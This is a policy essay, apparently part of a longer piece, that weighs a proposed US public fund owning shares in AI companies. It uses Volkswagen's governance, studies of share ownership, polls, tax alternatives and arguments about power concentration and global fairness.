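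Wilkins and Tucker cite Volkswagen as one of several well-known foreign companies with a public owner. Its history supports their argument on jobs but not on technical matters. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of Volkswagen's votes, enough under the company's unusual rules to block major decisions. The state's premier sits on the supervisory board, where workers' representatives hold half the seats. Together, the state and the workers have made it very hard for Volkswagen to close German factories. In late 2024 its managers considered closing at least three, but accepted a deal that cut jobs without immediate closures.

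The same owners missed the largest scandal in the company's history. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. The premier, Stephan Weil, said he had learned of it from the news. Before he spoke to the state parliament about the scandal, his office sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech. He said this was to check the facts.

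A factory closure is easy to see, and thousands of workers will warn the state's representatives about it, but only a small group inside the company understood the software. Many decisions about AI safety resemble the software case, because a director can't easily tell whether a model passed a test fairly. The fund could hire its own experts or ask the government's model testers for their results. But sharing those results would break down the separation between regulators and shareholders that is supposed to keep regulators neutral.

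Even a well-informed board may hear about a decision too late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Those directors had full legal control of OpenAI. A board can prevent this by requiring managers to get its approval before certain steps, such as training a model above a given size or giving a new model access to the company's own systems. This may be the most valuable thing a public majority on the board could do, since managers would have to raise these decisions even if nobody outside the company knew about them.

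### The case for legitimization

The opposing argument is that payments from the fund would give voters a stake in the value of AI companies, making them less likely to support strict rules. If the founders also kept control, the fund would make their position safer without limiting what they could do.

Zuckerman (2026) warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund "may simply protect AI companies against regulation and competition". Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favorable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

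That bargain is plausible for a small stake. If shareholders give away 5% of a company, they break even if its value rises by about 5.3%, because 95% of 1.053 is roughly 1. If they give away half, its value has to double. Sam Altman's position fits this pattern. When he met the senator around the start of June 2026, he said he wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but couldn't support 50%, according to Fortune (2026). Ordinary reluctance to give away half of a company could also explain his position, so it is weak evidence of his motives.

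Some researchers want a fund or something like it partly because it would calm the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. One reason it gave was that sharing the gains would reduce "popular political pressure for drastic responses".

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to share ownership. He wants people and governments around the world to buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people. Powerful shareholders would then have personal reasons to defend the companies against nationalization. Governments would still regulate the companies, but would promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom wants those promises to prevent measures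 similar to Sanders's levy.

Bostrom and the critics of a fund largely agree that wide ownership would protect AI companies from political pressure, but they disagree about whether that would be good. Weaker pressure makes everyone safer if the most likely drastic response is a panicked government takeover, but it could be disastrous if a long halt to training might one day be necessary. A country could face both dangers within a few years, and a fund can't weaken mistaken demands without also weakening justified ones.

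The legitimization argument also has weak points. A 5% stake in a $3 trillion company would pay each American about $22 a year, and few people would defend OpenAI for that amount. The $1,000 that Sanders projects could be enough, as Alaska's 1999 vote suggests, but his bill would also shift control by giving a government commission half of the votes. The argument is therefore strongest for a large fund without votes, which nobody in Washington has formally proposed.

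### Share ownership and political views

Three studies have tested whether owning shares changes people's politics.

Before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2018, *Valuing Peace*) randomly assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and participants could trade them weekly for up to seven weeks. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that participants wouldn't connect the questions with the assets.

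The assets moved votes towards parties that favored peace talks. Support for right-wing parties was 4 to 5 percentage points lower than the control group's 36%, and support for left-wing parties was 4 to 6 points higher than the control group's 25%. The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

Participants who no longer held shares on election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still did, and a $50 holding had almost as much effect as a $100 one, so participants weren't simply voting to raise the price of their shares. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy. Participants moved slightly to the right on economic policy.

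The evidence from England is closer to the question of regulating companies. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo studied how investing affects economic values. According to their summary for VoxEU, an economic research website, the study included 2,700 adults, most of whom had never invested in shares. They gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded shares in real companies, such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. Others traded assets linked to American baseball teams, and another group invested pretend money.

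People who traded real shares moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11% to 14% of the gap between the average Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on taxes and market regulation. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 24%. The baseball assets had a smaller effect that could have been chance, and pretend money had no detectable effect. How well the shares performed made little difference.

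*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) describes a natural experiment in Finland, where many people got their telephone service from regional companies owned by their customers. In the late 1990s, three of the 17 companies were listed on the stock market, and their roughly 400,000 customers received shares. About 120,000 of them had never owned listed shares before. Because the customers had already owned the companies, receiving the shares did not in itself make them richer.

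The researchers compared votes in areas where a company had converted with votes elsewhere. The later, published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* reports a rise of 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the vote for right-of-center parties. Money is unlikely to explain the rise, because a one-point cut in the tax rate would have saved a new shareholder only about 60 cents a year. The researchers also looked at companies that converted without listing their shares, and concluded that listed shares in particular had caused the change. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that owning a listed share leads people to think about issues as investors.

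All three studies support the idea that owning shares can change political views, but they give less support to the idea that people defend companies because they profit from them. In Israel, doubling the holding made little difference, although better returns seem to have strengthened the effect. In England, returns mattered little. Having a real investment and following it seems to have mattered most. A yearly check from a fund in Washington might not change views in the same way, because recipients wouldn't hold or choose shares or watch their prices. Individual accounts, such as Trump Accounts or the capital accounts that Anthropic favors, seem more likely to do so, but they would give the public no organized control.

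The effect might also increase support for some safety rules. In Israel, exposure to markets made people more willing to accept concessions that could prevent an economically costly conflict. By the same reasoning, people who followed AI shares might support measures to prevent an accident that could ruin the whole industry, but oppose rules that mainly lowered profits. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

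The measured effects are also small compared with current support for regulation. In a May 2026 poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. If a fund lowered that share by 7.5 points, the largest change of opinion in the English experiment, about 70% would still say this. The effect on the officials who write and enforce the rules may matter more, since they would see the fund's value every day.

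### What Americans say about a fund and who should run it

Poll results on public stakes in AI companies vary widely depending on the question. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% were in favor. When the question linked the fund to Sanders, support fell only to 64%, according to TechRadar.

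But when CNBC asked voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, only 19% said yes, while 49% said no and 32% were undecided, according to Opinion Today, a newsletter about polling. Verasight asked about a fund, which suggests a benefit to the public, while CNBC asked about government ownership. Respondents may also feel differently about AI companies than about companies in general.

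Napolitan News Service (2025) found similar uncertainty about an actual deal. Of 1,000 registered voters, 43% favored the government's stake in Intel and 38% opposed it. By 43% to 32%, they wanted the government to sell the shares as quickly as possible, whereas a permanent fund would keep them.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports 71% support for a fund that shares the wealth from AI with the public. But every policy in that survey had majority support, and 84% liked retraining programs. People who support every policy on a list may not be willing to give up one for another. None of these results shows how many people would still want a fund if it delayed a product they used, or if its payments shrank because the commission had put safety first.

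Voters are also divided over whether big technology companies or big government is the greater threat to the country's future. In June 2026, 52% chose the companies and 47% chose government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019. The shift helps explain why Sanders's idea has an audience, but nearly half of voters still see government, which would own the shares, as the greater threat.

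A fund under the present government would start with little public trust. In November 2026, 56% of registered voters disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that Democrats have only a small lead on trust, and that many people trust neither party or don't know which to trust.

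The most relevant survey dates from March and April 2025, before the current proposals. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the options, partnerships between several countries or between government and companies were more popular than the US government or private firms alone. Respondents also strongly favored oversight, and 48% rated its importance ten out of ten.

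The survey respondents' preferences fit poorly with a fund whose directors all depend on one president. A board with members chosen by several independent bodies, like the railroad workers' trust, would come closer to what they wanted, though the survey didn't ask about shareholding.

### A small stake, a cash tax and a half share

Comparing three hypothetical arrangements makes it easier to see what the shares themselves add. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion a year before tax, pays the full 21% corporate tax, and pays the remaining $79 billion to its owners.

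In one version, the public owns 5% of the company without voting rights and receives 5% of $79 billion, or $3.95 billion. In another, the government owns no shares and instead raises the company's tax rate by 3.95 percentage points, to just under 25%, which brings in the same amount. In the last, a public fund owns half of the company with full voting rights, and the president can dismiss the fund's board.

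| | 5% stake without votes | Cash tax | 50% voting stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income for the public, beyond the usual tax | $3.95 billion | $3.95 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Who controls the company | Same people as before | Same people as before | The fund, or the fund and the founder together |
| Can the public's representatives delay a model? | Not through the shares | Not through the tax | Yes, if the president allows it |
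| Do officials see a daily price for the public's claim? | Yes, if the company is listed | No | Yes, if the company is listed |
| How the arrangement could end | A sale of the shares | A new tax law | A sale or a new law |

The small stake and the tax would leave the same people in control of the company, and neither would constrain it. In principle they would also bring in the same money, but in practice a company can move profits abroad to avoid tax, and one that keeps its profits pays tax but no dividends. The small stake seems more likely to legitimize the company. Officials and citizens would think of themselves as owners, and the Finnish study suggests that this can change votes even when people's wealth stays the same. A voluntary gift of shares is also a bargain between the company and the government, whereas a tax applies whether or not the company has been friendly.

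The small stake may never happen. Cameron mentions a Washington Sun report that Altman privately rejected giving up the 5%, and an October 2026 interview in which Trump said of taking a stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

Sanders and Schneier also recommend a cash tax. They would separate the two purposes of the senator's bill, using taxes to share the money and other tools to influence the companies. They mention a tax on AI tokens and Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centers' energy use.

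An energy tax on data centers could raise as much money as a small fund, but not as much as a large one. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would roughly double what many large customers pay for electricity, and would raise $876 million a year from that data center. About 3.4 gigawatts of data centers would bring in $3 billion a year, the same as a $60 billion holding that paid out 5%. To bring in the $350 billion a year that Sanders's bill would authorize, data centers would have to draw about 400 gigawatts around the clock, roughly four-fifths of all the electricity the United States uses.

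Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning because its fund's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener and the government's dependence on them has held back climate policy. But Norway's largest source of petroleum revenue is a 78% tax on oil profits. If Norwegian governments are reluctant to restrict drilling, the tax is at least as likely a cause as the fund's shares, so the example also counts against relying on taxes.

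To gain influence, Sanders and Schneier want a "public option", meaning AI models that public institutions build and run. Private companies would have to match these models to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that was built by public researchers and runs on a public supercomputer. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

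A public model could give schools and hospitals an alternative if private companies raised prices or misused data. It would offer much less protection against a dangerous private model, because its developer could still release it. Sanders and Schneier present public AI as an addition to regulation, and governments would have to rely mainly on regulation to address the most serious risks.

Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI companies would first buy or seize their shares. The best answer is that directors can respond to new developments faster than Congress can. Bostrom also expects ordinary rulemaking to be too slow for rapidly improving AI, but suggests that the government could place its own representatives inside a company, or create a board to monitor it continuously, without owning shares. If Congress gave those representatives the power to stop a release, they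 could do most of what Sanders wants from the fund. The public would need a separate way to share in the profits, such as a tax.

### Power that moves to the state

The half share would be the only one of the three invented arrangements to constrain the company, but it could do so by moving power from several founders to one president. Suppose five equally important AI companies each have a different founder in control. For two decisions picked at random from across the industry, the chance that the same person controls both is 20%. If a president controls half of the decisions at every company and the founders keep the rest, the chance rises to 30%:

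(0.5 × 0.5) + 5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.30

If the fund wins a majority on every board, the chance is 100%. Economists use the same calculation to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. By this measure, Sanders's fund could make control of AI more concentrated even though it would take power from every founder.

Libertarian critics, including those at the Cato Institute, give this danger the most weight. Wilkins and Tucker cite a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a mostly libertarian law blog, whose headline called Sanders's plan dangerous and unconstitutional. When companies and the government are separate, a company can sue an agency that treats it unfairly, and an agency can fine a company that breaks the law. If officials control both, neither check is reliable.

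This could be worse with AI than with a state-owned railroad or steel mill. Bostrom notes that advanced AI might automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which could help someone carry out a coup. He also points out that government control doesn't guarantee democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman, President Franklin Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

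Supporters of a fund can reply that a president has to leave office after two terms, while Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta for as long as he keeps his shares. Courts, Congress and journalists also watch a president more closely than they watch a private company. And the government already has a great deal of power over AI companies, so a president who wanted to misuse AI might not need a shareholder vote. Bostrom describes how the government directs defense contractors without owning them. It does this as their main customer, and through security clearances, staff inside their facilities and the power to put its own orders first.

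But that reply also weakens the case for the fund. If the government can already direct the companies, it doesn't need half of their shares to make them safer. The shares would add a quieter way to use that power. An order to a defense contractor usually leaves a legal record, and the contractor can challenge it in court. A fund representative could make the same demand in a private board meeting, and Sanders's bill would protect the representative from lawsuits as long as the demand advanced one of the bill's five broad goals.

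The danger depends more on who can dismiss the fund's board than on the size of the stake. If five independent bodies each chose some of the board's members, no single person would control half of the decisions, but the board would also find it harder to agree to slow a company down. A golden share limited to blocking releases is another compromise. A president could still threaten to block a harmless model to get a favor, so the holder of the share should have to give reasons that a court can review.

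### People outside the United States

Sanders justifies the fund by arguing that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". By that reasoning, a Nigerian novelist or an Indian programmer whose work helped train a model would have the same claim as an American, but Sanders's bill would pay only people in the United States. A defender could reasonably say that governments have special duties to their own people, but that is a different argument, and it would justify taxing American companies whatever they had trained their models on.

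Bostrom estimates that a project owned entirely by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If the other 4.2% owned equal parts of the project, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

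That comparison matters less for Sanders's fund, which would take half of each company and leave the rest with private investors. An equal mix of the two patterns would have a coefficient of at most about 0.94, close to today's. The coefficient also measures wealth, not votes. Foreigners can already buy Anthropic's Class A shares, but their holders can't outvote the founders. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so open investment would leave most people with almost no stake. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf.

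O'Keefe and colleagues propose a clause through which companies would share profits across borders. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's total output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion. They admit that companies might find ways to avoid paying and that taxes might be better overall. However, an American tax would normally fund American programs.

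Money wouldn't protect people abroad from a dangerous model. They would be safer if an American fund delayed its release, though they would have had no vote in the decision. They would also bear some of the added risk if the fund pushed companies to sell more chips and services overseas to keep payments high. Their governments have more power over these sales than any small shareholder would, because they can tax or restrict AI services within their borders. A large market such as the European Union can also require safety tests before a product goes on sale. Small and poor countries have much less bargaining power, because a company can stop selling there.
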